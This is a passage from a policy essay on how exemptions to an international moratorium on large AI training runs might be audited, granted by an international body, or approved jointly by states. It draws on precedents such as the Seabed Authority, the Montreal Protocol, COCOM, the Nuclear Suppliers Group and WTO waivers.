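A fault that starts at a random time between audits will last, on average, half the interval before auditors can find it. A regulator that grants 40 exemptions a year would grant about 120 in that time under the six-year cycle that FATF now uses, or about ten with checks every six months.

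ICAO has trouble keeping up even with a much slower timetable. It completed 20 audit activities in 2025, while states postponed seven, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). Its new head of monitoring, Serkan Simitcioglu, sees a clear need to explore time limits on old audit results. The FAA already considers ICAO's audit information of limited value after two years.

For AI, auditors could check files every six months without saying in advance which ones they wanted, and examine laws, budgets and staffing every two years. That would be affordable if few states had developers large enough to need exemptions. States should not be able to postpone these visits. If the auditors couldn't get in, the regulator's power to grant new exemptions should lapse until they could.

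### A penalty for the United States or China

None of these audit systems has imposed a serious penalty on either country. Cutting off chip supplies, which Trager and colleagues favour, could hurt China and, in principle, the United States, whose developers depend on Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking machines. But all three governments rely on American military protection, so they are unlikely to enforce an auditor's verdict against Washington.

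A more realistic penalty would be to take away the regulator's right to decide alone. After a failed audit, each new exemption from that country would need a second approval from abroad until the auditors confirmed that the regulator had corrected the faults. Existing exemptions could continue unless the auditors had found them dangerous. Similarly, when the FAA warns a foreign authority of a possible downgrade, it freezes that country's services at current levels before completing the formal assessment.

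A failed audit would slow American and Chinese developers' projects and expose them to a rival's veto, which would give the developers a reason to want a competent regulator at home. If a government ignored this penalty and let a company train anyway, the run would openly violate the moratorium instead of being a disputed exemption. Other states could then respond as they would to any other illegal training.

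The penalty for failing an audit would have to be automatic. If it required consensus, the failing country could block it, and if it went to a vote, many governments would hesitate to offend a superpower. The agreement could specify that a regulator fails if, for example, more than one in ten of its exemptions lack an adequate technical finding. The auditors would then face great pressure to count nine bad files in a hundred instead of eleven, so no government should be able to dismiss them or hold back their report.

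Either country could still leave the moratorium, as Japan left the whaling convention. The penalty can bind a country only while it would rather accept foreign approval for a time than have the other country start training without limits.

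## What happens when an international body decides directly?

If an international body granted exemptions itself, nobody would have to audit national regulators for favouritism. The nearest working example is the International Seabed Authority (ISA) in Jamaica, which decides who may look for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Mining companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

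Giving control to the International Seabed Authority (ISA) was easier in one respect than giving it to an AI body would be. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state can claim the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, so the convention's members gave up no territory when they let the ISA control it. An AI body would make decisions about data centres inside its members' borders.

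### From a sponsoring state to the Council

A company can apply to the International Seabed Authority (ISA) only if a member state sponsors it and takes responsibility for making it follow the rules. On 8 September 2025 the ISA (2025) announced an application from Impossible Metals Bahrain, sponsored by Bahrain, to explore six blocks of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The blocks are in a reserved area. Developed states give up such areas when they apply for their own sites, and the ISA keeps them for developing countries and its own mining company.

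Applications go first to the Legal and Technical Commission, which has 41 expert members and meets for two weeks twice a year. Impossible Metals presented its plan on 24 February 2026 and again on 5 March, and answered written questions in between. The commission then prepared more questions and postponed the case to its next meeting, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026). By July the company had made material changes to its application. The International Seabed Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* (2026) records that the commission postponed the case again, to the first part of the 2027 session. If that meeting is in February, the company will have waited about 17 months without a recommendation, although its own changes caused part of the delay.

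The commission's recommendation goes to the Council of 36 member states. A successful applicant gets a 15-year contract to explore and can ask for extensions of up to five years each. It needs separate approval to mine.

### How two states can save an application

The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) set the voting rule when it revised the seabed part of the convention to meet the objections of developed countries. If the commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

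The chambers are groups of states with similar interests. Four large consumers or importers of the minerals form one chamber, four states that have invested heavily in seabed mining form another, and four major exporters form a third. The developing states among the other 24 members form the fourth.

If all 36 members vote, rejecting a plan that has a favourable recommendation takes 24 votes, including at least three of the four in each small chamber. Two investor states can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members want to refuse. Without a favourable recommendation, the Council can still approve the plan by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority with no chamber opposed. Thirteen states, or three in one small chamber, can then block it.

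The first rule makes it hard to reject a recommended plan. If each member independently had an 80 per cent chance of voting to reject one, the opponents would nearly always have their 24 votes. But they would also need at least three votes out of four in each of the three small chambers. The chance of that is about 82 per cent in each chamber, so they would succeed only about 55 per cent of the time. If each member opposed one application in five for political reasons, as in the earlier estimate for the MIRI drafts, the Council would almost never reject anything the experts had recommended.

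This protects well against a hostile government. It also leaves most of the real power with the commission, which decides by a simple majority of the members voting.

### Contracts, delays and complaints

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The ISA's Council can decide quickly once its expert commission has finished its review. ISA records show that the Council approved seven exploration plans at one meeting in July 2014 and all seven contract extensions before it in December 2021, both times on the commission's recommendation.

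Such results don't prove that the commission is lenient, because applicants can correct weak plans while it questions them. The commission also criticises contractors. By early 2026 it had singled out nine for special attention, and some of their answers did not satisfy it.

Lack of time is a more obvious problem. In March 2026 the commission finished only six of the eight extension requests it had to review. It asked for more administrative and technical help, and in July the Council told the ISA's staff to deliver documents a week before each meeting.

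Several members and observers also complained about secrecy that month, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). In the last hour of its session, the Council passed several decisions that it had discussed only in closed meetings, including its response to the commission's reports.

The most disputed decision was an extension for Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, while another of the firm's subsidiaries was asking the United States for permission to mine outside the ISA system. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the ISA found the company had met all the criteria for renewal. Those criteria are narrow. The contractor must have made good-faith efforts, and either circumstances beyond its control or poor market conditions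 must have kept it from moving on to mining. Greenpeace International called the extension a dangerous precedent.

Narrow criteria make decisions predictable and make it harder for a rival government to invent objections. But they can prevent an approver from considering something important. For example, an AI body with a fixed list of criteria might have to ignore a developer's illegal training run in another country if the list didn't cover such violations.

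The ISA has also failed to agree on rules for mining itself. The commission produced a first draft in 2019. In June 2021 Nauru used a clause that gives the Council two years to finish the rules once a state requests them. IISD explains that if the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider a pending application and "provisionally approve" it. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) pointed out that even without finished rules, rejecting a recommended plan would still require a two-thirds majority, which is difficult to reach.

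The deadline passed in 2023, and the Council still had no rules in July 2026. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause on seabed mining. Nobody has tested the clause, because no company has yet applied to the ISA for permission to mine.

The lesson for an AI moratorium is that states should agree on the exemption criteria before it takes effect. If they created the approving body first and left the criteria for later, a government that wanted no exemptions could block them by prolonging the negotiations.

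### The United States issues its own licences

The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 law allows its ocean agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), to license American companies to mine the international seabed, but the law had been largely unused. In March 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company announced that it would apply under it.

President Trump signed an order to speed up such permits on 24 April 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) gives national security as a reason and refers to supplies "independent of foreign adversary control". In January 2026 NOAA let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, instead of one after the other. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) states that the ISA regulates mining for countries that have joined the convention, which the United States has not.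 About 99 per cent of the 24,441 comments NOAA received opposed seabed mining or the rule change, though most were copies of a few texts.

Companies have responded quickly. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, they have applied for or already hold American rights to an area about half the size of the area the ISA has designated for mining, according to a Mongabay analysis in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Most of these applications came within a year and a half, whereas the ISA has been issuing licences for 25 years. Some of the American areas overlap with areas under ISA contract, and about 80,000 square kilometres fall within the reserved areas.

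NOAA has since certified The Metals Company's exploration application, a step before the licence. Conservation groups sued in September 2026 because the agency had not released the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

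The ISA's secretary-general has said that mining without the ISA would violate international law. But the ISA has no power over the American government, so it has turned to its own contractors. In January 2026 it asked all 21 whether anything might put them in breach of their obligations, and all replied that nothing did. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company then took the ISA to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in July told it to explain the procedure behind its inquiry. The ISA's members couldn't agree to ask the tribunal for an opinion on whether mining outside the system is legal.

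The members have tried hard to bring the United States in, but the offer of a Council seat has evidently not been enough. The 1994 agreement offers a seat to the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States. In July 2026 the members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined.

Delay probably made the problem worse, since The Metals Company turned to the U.S. government after waiting years for mining rules. A slow AI body would give developers a similar reason to lobby their governments to leave the moratorium. The consequences would also come sooner. Commercial seabed mining has not begun anywhere, but a developer with enough chips could start a forbidden training run within days.

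### The plan for an atomic authority

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a far more powerful body. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee that asked five consultants to design a system of international control. The consultants included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company.

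The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, rejected a system of national plants under international inspection. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at the owner's intentions. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority do the dangerous work itself. The Authority would control uranium and thorium supplies, run the plants that made bomb material, and carry out any research on atomic explosives.

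States and companies could do safer work under licence, including work with small research reactors, radioactive isotopes for medicine, and power reactors using "denatured" fuel. The consultants believed this fuel would be hard to turn into a weapon, but denaturing offered less protection than they had hoped.

Under the same division for AI, a hospital group could train its model under licence, while the riskiest safety experiments would take place in the international body's own data centre. No company would own a model produced by those experiments, but the body would need exceptional security. The licensed projects could still pose a risk because a medical model, like denatured material, may be easier to convert to other uses than experts expect.

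Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It would give an international authority "managerial control or ownership" of all dangerous atomic activities and power to "control, inspect, and license" the rest. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to block it. Otherwise, any of the five permanent members could break the agreement and veto its own punishment. The veto would remain in place for other matters.

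Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Under Baruch's plan the United States would keep its bombs while the control system came into operation in stages, and the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to outsiders early on. Soviet leaders also expected America's friends to have a majority in the authority. The authority's power over mines and reactors would have let it interfere heavily in the Soviet planned economy, and without the veto Moscow couldn't have stopped it.

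The UN's atomic commission endorsed the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin already had a weapons programme, so he might have refused even a fairer plan.

### Would governments hand over this much control?

A government would worry first about security, because the AI body might refuse a training run that the government considered vital to its defence. But a refusal would only hold the government to the moratorium it had already accepted. In return, it would know that its rivals couldn't approve their own projects either. That would reassure it only if governments could detect secret training. A government that suspected a rival of cheating would want to decide for itself, as the Soviet Union did.

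Applications would also reveal secrets to the body's staff. Like the auditors, the staff could work on site without taking copies, and they could divide the work so that few people saw a whole project. Governments would still have reason to be suspicious. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying.

Voters can't remove international officials, and a country may feel that nobody is accountable to it for a bad decision. But member states can appoint those officials for fixed terms, require published reasons and give applicants a right of appeal. The case that two mining contractors brought against the International Seabed Authority (ISA) shows that such a body can be made to explain its decisions. Euro-area governments already accept the European Central Bank as a supervisor of their largest banks, but a country's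 constitution may not allow similar delegation over AI.

Capture by rivals is the hardest of these worries to answer, because either superpower could fill the body with friendly officials or use its influence over smaller members. The ISA's chambers offer some protection. If the United States and one ally held two of the four seats in a chamber, China couldn't get a majority to reject an American project that the experts had recommended. But this doesn't help if China has influenced the experts. To guard against that, the agreement could cap the number of staff from any one country and have officials from several countries review each case.

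### What would make such a body legitimate?

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for global institutions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought the consent of states was too weak a test by itself, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often have little real choice. Full global democracy was too demanding, since the institutions it would need don't exist. Their standard has several parts:

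- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not take part in serious violations of human rights.
- It provides benefits that people couldn't get from a feasible alternative.
- Its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and stated goals.
- It gives outsiders enough information to judge its performance and challenge it.

The ISA does fairly well on consent because it has 172 member states, including most democracies. Its benefit is easier to see now that companies are making overlapping claims under American law. Its closed meetings are a weakness because outsiders can't easily check whether the Council considered the evidence.

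An AI body would have more trouble with the first and last of these conditions. China is not a democracy, so its consent would not help meet Buchanan and Keohane's first condition, but the moratorium would hardly work without that consent. The body would also struggle to meet the last condition because it would have to withhold code and security details from the public. It could still publish the developer's name, the permitted FLOP, the purpose and the reasons for its decision, and let independent experts with security clearance read the rest.

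### What governments said in 2026

Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. The same month, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay opposed the panel, even though it can only give advice. Trump repeated the American position at the UN in September.

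China is more open to the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September that China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The proposal covers cooperation and common rules but doesn't give foreign officials the power to refuse Chinese training runs. China may find it easy to support oversight in general as long as the United States is certain to block it.

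Many other states want some international role, as the General Assembly vote and the 22-country declaration on human control indicate. But neither commits governments to let an international body decide on their own companies' projects.

American opposition could change after a serious accident, or if Washington came to fear Chinese models more than foreign officials. It did propose the Baruch Plan when it was the only nuclear power. But as of December 2026, international approval looks like the design the United States is least likely to accept.

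### The medical model before an international body

Suppose the Japanese developer applied on 1 January 2028 to a body that worked like the ISA. Japan would sponsor the application, and the experts would examine the 3 × 10^24 FLOP training run at their meeting in late February and early March. If they recommended it at that meeting and the Council did nothing for 60 days, the developer would have its exemption in early May. Approval would take about four months, compared with three months for the training itself on 1,000 H100 chips. One round of further questions would delay the decision until September. At the pace of the Bahrain application, the developer would still have no recommendation in mid-2029.

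Most of this delay comes from the experts meeting only four weeks a year. A permanent staff could start work on the day the application arrived, and reviewing one medical model shouldn't take longer than training it. The staff would need to be large enough to handle several applications at once and be paid salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

The developer would be much safer from political obstruction than under MIRI's later draft, which gives the United States and China vetoes. Japan's regulator could no longer favour the developer by approving a weak application. But if the experts missed a danger, the Council would find it very hard to overrule them. The ISA's rule therefore suits the medical model better than a safety experiment at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, where a mistake could do much more harm.

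The AI body should also change the sponsorship rule. The Metals Company is Canadian but has worked through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. An AI developer could do the same in whichever country would scrutinize the project least. If the sponsor had to be the state where the chips are, the government responsible for the project would also be able to switch it off.

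## What happens when states must approve jointly?

Governments that won't let an international body decide on exemptions could decide jointly instead. Every member would then have a say in every other member's projects. Each member's influence would depend on the voting rule, especially on what happens when states disagree or don't respond.

### Three rules and their defaults

Whether states decide by consensus or by qualified majority, a large training run stays forbidden until they approve an exemption. One government can block an exemption under consensus, often just by asking for more time, but a qualified majority can approve it over a single government's objection.

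A silence procedure permits the training run unless a government objects, so a government that wants to stop it has to read the file and object openly before the deadline. In most versions, a single objection blocks the proposal or sends it to a meeting.

If each of *n* states independently approves an application with probability *p*, the chance of consensus is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

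chance of consensus = p^n

The table assumes that each state has a 95 per cent chance of approving.

| Number of states | Chance of consensus | Chance of a two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90%, because both votes are needed |
| 15 | 46% | Over 99.9% |
| 45 | 10% | Over 99.9% |

A majority rule looks far better here only because the application deserves approval. Suppose instead that a dangerous project has misleading paperwork, and each of 15 states has an even chance of approving it. A two-thirds majority rule would let it through about 15 per cent of the time, and a consensus rule about once in 33,000.

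Counting silence as approval helps applicants when objecting takes effort. If half of the governments that dislike a project don't object, the chance of approval with 15 states rises from 46 to 68 per cent. That is useful if their reasons for disliking it were petty, but dangerous if they stayed silent because they had too few experts to finish reading the application.

### Why real votes aren't independent

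The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties. If each independently approved 95 per cent of proposals, they would reach consensus on about one in 26,000, yet they have agreed on exemptions by consensus for two decades. Delegates read the same expert reports, follow their allies, and rewrite a proposal until the remaining opponents can accept it. Proposals that are certain to fail seldom reach a decision.

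Powerful governments can also change other governments' votes by threatening retaliation, even when majority rule denies them a formal veto. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, backed a plan to put a price on ships' carbon emissions by 63 votes to 16. When they met in October to adopt it, the Trump administration was threatening to retaliate against supporters, and members voted to postpone the decision for a year, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. SWZ|Maritime's *IMO MEPC works towards consensus on net zero framework* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the agency was trying to rebuild consensus and planned to resume the suspended session on 4 December.

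### From a strawberry field to 198 governments

The longest record of joint exemptions concerns methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers use on soil before planting and millers use in their buildings. Developed countries had to stop making and importing it by 2005. The ban applies even to critical uses, "save to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" them, according to the treaty wording that the U.S. government cited in its own exemption request.

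A use is critical if losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. The government requesting the exemption judges the first condition itself but must persuade the protocol's experts on the second. New production is allowed only if existing stocks can't meet the need.

Farmers cannot apply to the parties directly. In the United States they had to go through the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and a notice from the EPA (2015) set the deadline at 15 September, three years before the year of use. A grower who wanted the gas for 2018 would have faced this calendar, based on that notice and the expert committee's timetable in the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*:

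| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2015 | The grower applies to the EPA |
| 24 January 2016 | The US government sends its nominations to the protocol's secretariat |
| 28 February | Experts send their first findings and questions to the committee's chairs |
| 28 March | The government answers |
| Mid-May | The secretariat publishes the experts' recommendations |
| Early July | The government can discuss them with the experts |
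| Early August | The government submits any further evidence or appeal |
| Early October | The experts issue their final report |
| October to December | The parties decide |
| 1 January 2018 | The grower can use the gas, once the EPA has issued its own rule |

The whole process takes more than two years, although the international part takes less than one. Canada's nominations are for the following year, so its growers wait less time. But the Government of Canada says that a nomination arriving after 24 January is not considered until the next round.

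The burden of proof is on the nominating government. The experts can recommend the full amount, recommend less, reject the nomination or say they cannot assess it. If they treat the same use differently in two countries, they have to explain why. This makes it harder for them to favour one country, and it lets other governments debate the experts' reasons instead of relying on national suspicion.

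The nominations can be very detailed. In July 2005 the parties approved 40.854 tonnes for American dry-cured ham and 0.914 tonnes for American research on eggplants, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005). Few foreign ministries have specialists in such uses, so most governments depend on the experts' advice.

### The American request for 2005

The United States asked to keep using methyl bromide in 2005 at 39 per cent of its 1991 level, the largest request from any country, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The State Department argued that alternatives had taken much longer to develop than expected (FreightWaves, *U.S., 11 other countries will continue methyl bromide use in 2005*).

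The parties failed to agree in Nairobi in November 2003. Without an agreement, farmers would have had no exemption, so the parties called the first extraordinary meeting in the protocol's history, in Montreal on 24–26 March 2004. They prepared with two rounds of informal talks, and the expert committee held an extra meeting in Los Angeles in February.

The United States wanted approval for several years at once. It asked for 9,446 tonnes in 2005, 8,943 in 2006 and 8,425 in 2007, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decision submitted by the United States of America*. The European Union wanted yearly decisions and smaller amounts every year.

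The parties approved the amounts the experts had recommended, except that Spain got more. The United States received 8,942 of the 13,438 tonnes approved for eleven countries, according to India Environment Portal's *Disruptive US* (2004). That was about 500 tonnes less than the American draft had proposed, and 35 per cent of the 1991 level. *A Step Backwards for the Ozone Layer* (Leahy, 2004) reports that new production could not exceed 30 per cent of that level and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The exemption covered only one year. Further approvals later raised the American total for 2005 to 37 per cent of the 1991 level.

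Any of the dissatisfied governments could have blocked this compromise, but a state has little use for a veto if it believes that using it could destroy the treaty. One reason they didn't block it may be that they feared the United States would withdraw. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) mentions rumours of an American withdrawal, which high-level officials rebutted.

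Joint approval is also a weaker check when the experts can't verify applications. The expert committee told the meeting that it gave governments the "benefit of the doubt" when it could not verify their information, and many delegates disliked this. David Doniger, of the American environmental group NRDC, argued that the resulting exemptions were far too generous. According to PANNA, which campaigns against pesticides, he said that all American users together had used 15 per cent less in 2003 than the "critical" users alone were allowed in 2005. NRDC sued the EPA over the exemptions, and the case raised the question of whether the parties' decisions bind American regulators.

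### Twenty years to reach zero

The exemptions did shrink. These are the American figures from the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, as percentages of the 1991 level:

| Year of use | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Each year from 2005 to 2013, the parties granted 86 to 95 per cent of what the United States asked for, so most of the decline came from smaller requests. The process probably encouraged smaller requests, because the government had to defend its remaining uses each year and submit a plan for ending them. But farmers were also finding alternatives, and the figures can't show how much each cause contributed.

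Countries' total requests for methyl bromide fell from 18,700 tonnes for 2005 to 2.85 tonnes for 2025, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The last request came from Canada, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records that the parties granted it in full and that Canada promised not to ask again for 2026. The panel warns that unreported stocks may amount to about 1,000 tonnes, so actual use may have fallen less than requests did.

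The need for repeated approval probably helped most here, and AI exemptions would lack it. A farmer needs more gas every year, which gives the parties a new chance to cut the amount, but a developer needs only one approval to train a model.

Requiring consensus can also block the work of the institutions around exemptions. In November 2025 the parties couldn't agree on one seat on the ten-member committee that handles violations, and the committee could not meet without its full membership. Delegates settled the matter in July 2026, just in time to avoid the first vote in the protocol's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). The rules allow a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, and the prospect of one may have helped end the deadlock.

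### Fifteen allies and one frequent objector

Export controls are a closer parallel than the strawberry case, because the states in a moratorium would be rivals with advanced technology to protect. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which kept lists of goods that members agreed not to sell to communist countries. A company that wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland applied through its government for an exception, and the members had to approve it unanimously.

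COCOM had 15 members in the 1970s, so the simple arithmetic would predict consensus 46 per cent of the time. In practice they approved nearly everything they decided. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) gives these numbers:

| Year | Applications | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
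| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

Of the 867 applications that ended in approval or refusal in 1977, members approved 96 per cent. If 15 states had decided independently, each would have needed a 99.8 per cent chance of approving an application to produce that rate. Almost all the refusals came from the United States, which objected in 30 of the 31 cases.

American companies made about 40 per cent of the applications in both years. From 1974 to 1977 COCOM refused 101 applications, and none of them was American. The US government screened its own companies' applications more strictly than most allies did before submitting them, so these figures don't prove favouritism. But European governments also had little to gain from blocking American applications, because the United States could block theirs.

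Members could also block a sale without openly refusing it, by delaying the decision. COCOM's rules set an 18-day deadline, with an automatic two-week extension and further weeks if the applicant's government agreed. The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member because several of its departments had to review each case. Allied officials suspected that the United States was holding up European sales to help American companies. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that members sometimes blocked a technology until they had developed it themselves.

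COCOM had no treaty and no enforcement power. A government could go ahead after a refusal by declaring a national interest, but this happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, governments settled difficult cases privately without bringing them to the committee. After COCOM ended in 1994, its members moved to a system in which each government decides on its own exports, according to the House Select Committee's *Statutory and Regulatory Controls*.

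The record suggests that consensus can handle about a thousand cases a year when members broadly trust one another. The main opponent was an ally of every applicant. Under an AI moratorium, the United States and China would each have stronger reasons to object, and each might have secrets in its own applications that it wouldn't want the other to read.

### An exemption for India

A powerful member state can get a controversial exemption approved even when decisions require consensus, as happened in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2008 the group was made up of 45 countries that export nuclear materials and technology. Its guidelines barred most nuclear exports to countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless international inspectors could monitor all their nuclear activities. India had nuclear weapons, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not accept inspections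 at its military sites.

The United States wanted an exemption so that companies could sell reactors and fuel for India's civilian programme. At a meeting in August 2008, members proposed dozens of amendments. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that wanted stricter conditions, including an end to trade if India tested another bomb.

Senior American officials lobbied the holdouts, and on 5 September India's foreign minister repeated a promise not to test. The group adopted the waiver the next day. It covered civilian sites under international inspection and allowed members to call for consultations if circumstances changed, but it had no clause automatically ending trade if India tested.

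By this arithmetic, 45 states would have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing. The pressure on the objectors mattered more, because a few small countries had to decide whether to stand alone against the United States, India and the companies hoping for contracts. They won some changes, so the consensus rule gave them influence over the terms even though they couldn't realistically keep blocking the decision.

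The waiver also led to arguments for other exemptions. China later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, also outside the treaty, without asking the group for a waiver, claiming that an older agreement covered them. If the members of a moratorium gave in to pressure and exempted an American project, China might similarly use an old contract or a generous definition to justify its own project without seeking another vote.

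### When silence means approval

UN sanctions committees consist of the 15 members of the Security Council. They normally decide by consensus, often by circulating a proposal and adopting it if no member objects by a deadline.

Some exemptions have an even stronger default toward approval. In December 2002 the council allowed governments to release frozen money to people on its terrorism list for basic expenses such as food, rent and medicine. A government had to notify the committee and could release the money unless the committee decided against it within 48 hours. The council extended this period to three working days in 2006. The North Korean sanctions have a similar rule, with a period of five working days. For extraordinary expenses, governments need the committee's express approval.

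A negative decision is a decision by the committee, so as the rule is worded, all 15 members would have to agree to refuse a request for rent money. One hostile member can't stop it. The same committee therefore has opposite defaults for different requests, depending on how much harm a mistake could do.

Approvals can stall when any one member can object and no deadline applies to the objection, as happened under the UN sanctions on Iraq. From 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil and spend the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods, and a sanctions committee reviewed the contracts. Any committee member could place a contract on hold while it asked questions. By mid-2002 about 2,000 contracts worth more than $5 billion were on hold, and the United States had placed most of the holds. Many of these contracts were for equipment that was meant for water, electricity and other services but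 might also have had military uses.

American officials had a problem, since a pump or a computer can be used in a hospital or a weapons plant. But the member that placed a hold wasn't harmed by the delay and didn't have to persuade the other members.

The Security Council narrowed the committee's role in stages. In 1999 it created lists of ordinary goods that UN staff could approve themselves. In May 2002 it introduced a long list of goods with possible military uses. UN experts had ten working days to check each contract for listed goods, and only those goods went to the committee.

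Twenty years later, in December 2022, the council went further and gave humanitarian work by the UN and many aid organisations a general exemption from its asset freezes, so they no longer had to ask each time. This prevented much delay, but a class exemption for medical AI would be riskier because an unexamined model could do far more harm than an unexamined payment.

### A majority vote that members avoid

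World Trade Organization (WTO) members can waive a trade obligation in exceptional circumstances, even if some members object. They first have up to 90 days to try to reach consensus. If they fail, each of the 166 members has one vote, and three-quarters of them (125) can grant the waiver. A waiver must state its conditions and an end date, and members review it annually if it lasts more than a year.

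WTO members voted briefly in 1995, then agreed that November to keep seeking consensus on waivers. They can still legally vote, but large trading countries dislike a procedure that could produce decisions against them, and smaller countries don't want to lose the protection of consensus.

The effect was clear during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to waive patents and other intellectual property rights on vaccines, treatments and tests. More than 100 countries supported them, but the European Union, Switzerland and Britain resisted. Members took 20 months to reach a much narrower agreement, which covered only vaccines and mainly patents. By then, in June 2022, the worst vaccine shortages were over.

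Supporters may not have had 125 firm votes, so the consensus rule may not have been the only cause of the delay. A waiver passed by vote might also have accomplished little if the countries with the vaccine companies had refused to share their know-how. AI poses the reverse problem, because a state with its own chips can carry out a training run that the majority has refused. Majority voting would therefore be more useful for overriding one member's objection to a harmless project than for enforcing a refusal against a superpower.

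### Trading one approval for another

States can trade their votes for things they want from each other. In 2000 the European Union and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries asked the WTO for a waiver so that Europe could keep giving those countries better access to its market. Thailand and the Philippines held out because they wanted lower European tariffs on their canned tuna, a demand unrelated to whether the waiver was justified. The European Union agreed to talks on tuna, the waiver passed in November 2001, and both countries later got a quota at a reduced tariff.

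With AI, governments could trade exemptions directly. Suppose a moratorium has 15 members, and several of them want training runs like the one in the earlier example, each worth 90 to its home state and carrying an expected harm of 300. If the harm falls equally on all members, each bears 20 for every run. A state that takes part in a deal to approve *k* such runs, one for each participant, gets:

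90 − 20k

If only two states have vetoes, they can approve each other's training runs and gain 50 each, while the other 13 lose about 40 each. A two-thirds majority needs ten votes, and a deal among ten states that each wanted a run would leave each of them worse off by 110. Such deals benefit their members only in groups of up to four. Requiring many states to approve can therefore protect outsiders, although it also makes harmless projects harder to approve.

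This makes trading a greater danger under Scher and colleagues' plan than under the earlier draft, which had a 15-seat council. In the later plan, the Coalition Technical Body would still have to grant both exemptions, but the United States and China together can dismiss its director.

The model leaves out side payments like the tuna quota. A superpower could buy the ten votes with chips, aid or market access, and many small countries might accept little in return because each would bear only a small share of the harm. The methyl bromide decisions also gave countries some opportunity to trade votes, since the parties approved eleven countries' requests in one package. But there is no direct evidence that the eleven did so, and the European Union pushed for tighter limits even though Italy and Spain had large requests.

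A technical finding on each application makes trades easier to notice. States could also decide on applications one at a time, publish each government's vote and reasons, and bar the applicant's government from voting.

### The medical model under each rule

Suppose the Japanese developer files its application for 3 × 10^24 FLOP on 1 January 2028. These are the dates if the states followed each timetable exactly:

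| Rule | Timetable copied from | Decision | Who can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus at an annual meeting | Methyl bromide | November 2028 | Any state |
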